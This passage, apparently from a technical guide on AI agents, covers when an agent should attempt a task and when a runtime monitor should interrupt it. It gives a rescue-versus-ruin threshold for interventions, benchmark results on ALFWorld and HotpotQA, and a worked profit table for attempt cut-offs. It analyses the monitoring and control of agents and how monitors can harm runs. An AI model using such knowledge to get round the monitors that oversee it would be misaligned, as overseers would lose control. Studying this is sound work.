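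An intervention can also spoil a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, call the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues *r*, and the share of successful runs that it ruins *d*. If *p* is the failure rate without intervention, intervening helps only when

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

The threshold for intervening works like the attempt threshold, with rescued runs as the gain and ruined runs as the loss. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, interventions rescued 12% of the failing runs and ruined 56% of the successful ones, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, so intervening should help a little. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best method raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The 56% is a rough estimate because the pilot had few successful runs.

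Acting on accurate warnings can still do harm on easier tasks. One monitor predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94, but on HotpotQA questions, undoing the agent's last action when the monitor raised an alarm reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. The same intervention left GLM-4.7 at 70%. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to answer correctly. *Learn then Bet* (2026) offers statistical guarantees on how often a monitor interrupts needlessly, but notes that the effect of an interruption on the rest of the run depends on the application.

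### Set the cut-off

Raising the cut-off reduces wasted attempts but increases needless refusals. Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks and each success is worth $1. It forecasts a 95% chance of success on 40 tasks and can solve 28 of them, 85% on 30 tasks and can solve 12, and 60% on 30 tasks and can solve 3. The last three columns show the total profit for different costs of failure.

| Attempt if the forecast is at least | Wasted attempts | Needless refusals | Failure costs $0.25 | Failure costs $1 | Failure costs $4 |
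|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (every task) | 57 | 0 | $28.75 | −$14 | −$185 |
| 85% | 30 | 3 | **$32.50** | $10 | −$80 |
| 95% | 12 | 15 | $25 | **$16** | −$20 |
| Attempt nothing | 0 | 43 | $0 | $0 | **$0** |

When a failure costs $1, the agent would attempt every task if it trusted its own forecasts, because they are all above the 50% threshold, and it would lose $14. If it used the actual success rates of 70%, 40% and 10% instead, it would attempt only the first group and earn $16. It would then decline 15 tasks it could have completed, but this is worth accepting because it can't tell them apart from the 45 declined tasks it would have failed.

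A good check could reduce both costs. When a failure costs $1, a check that reliably shows whether the agent can solve a task is worth up to 40 cents per task in the middle group. Checking all 30 tasks at 10 cents each would cost $3 and find the 12 that the agent can solve, raising total profit from $16 to $25.
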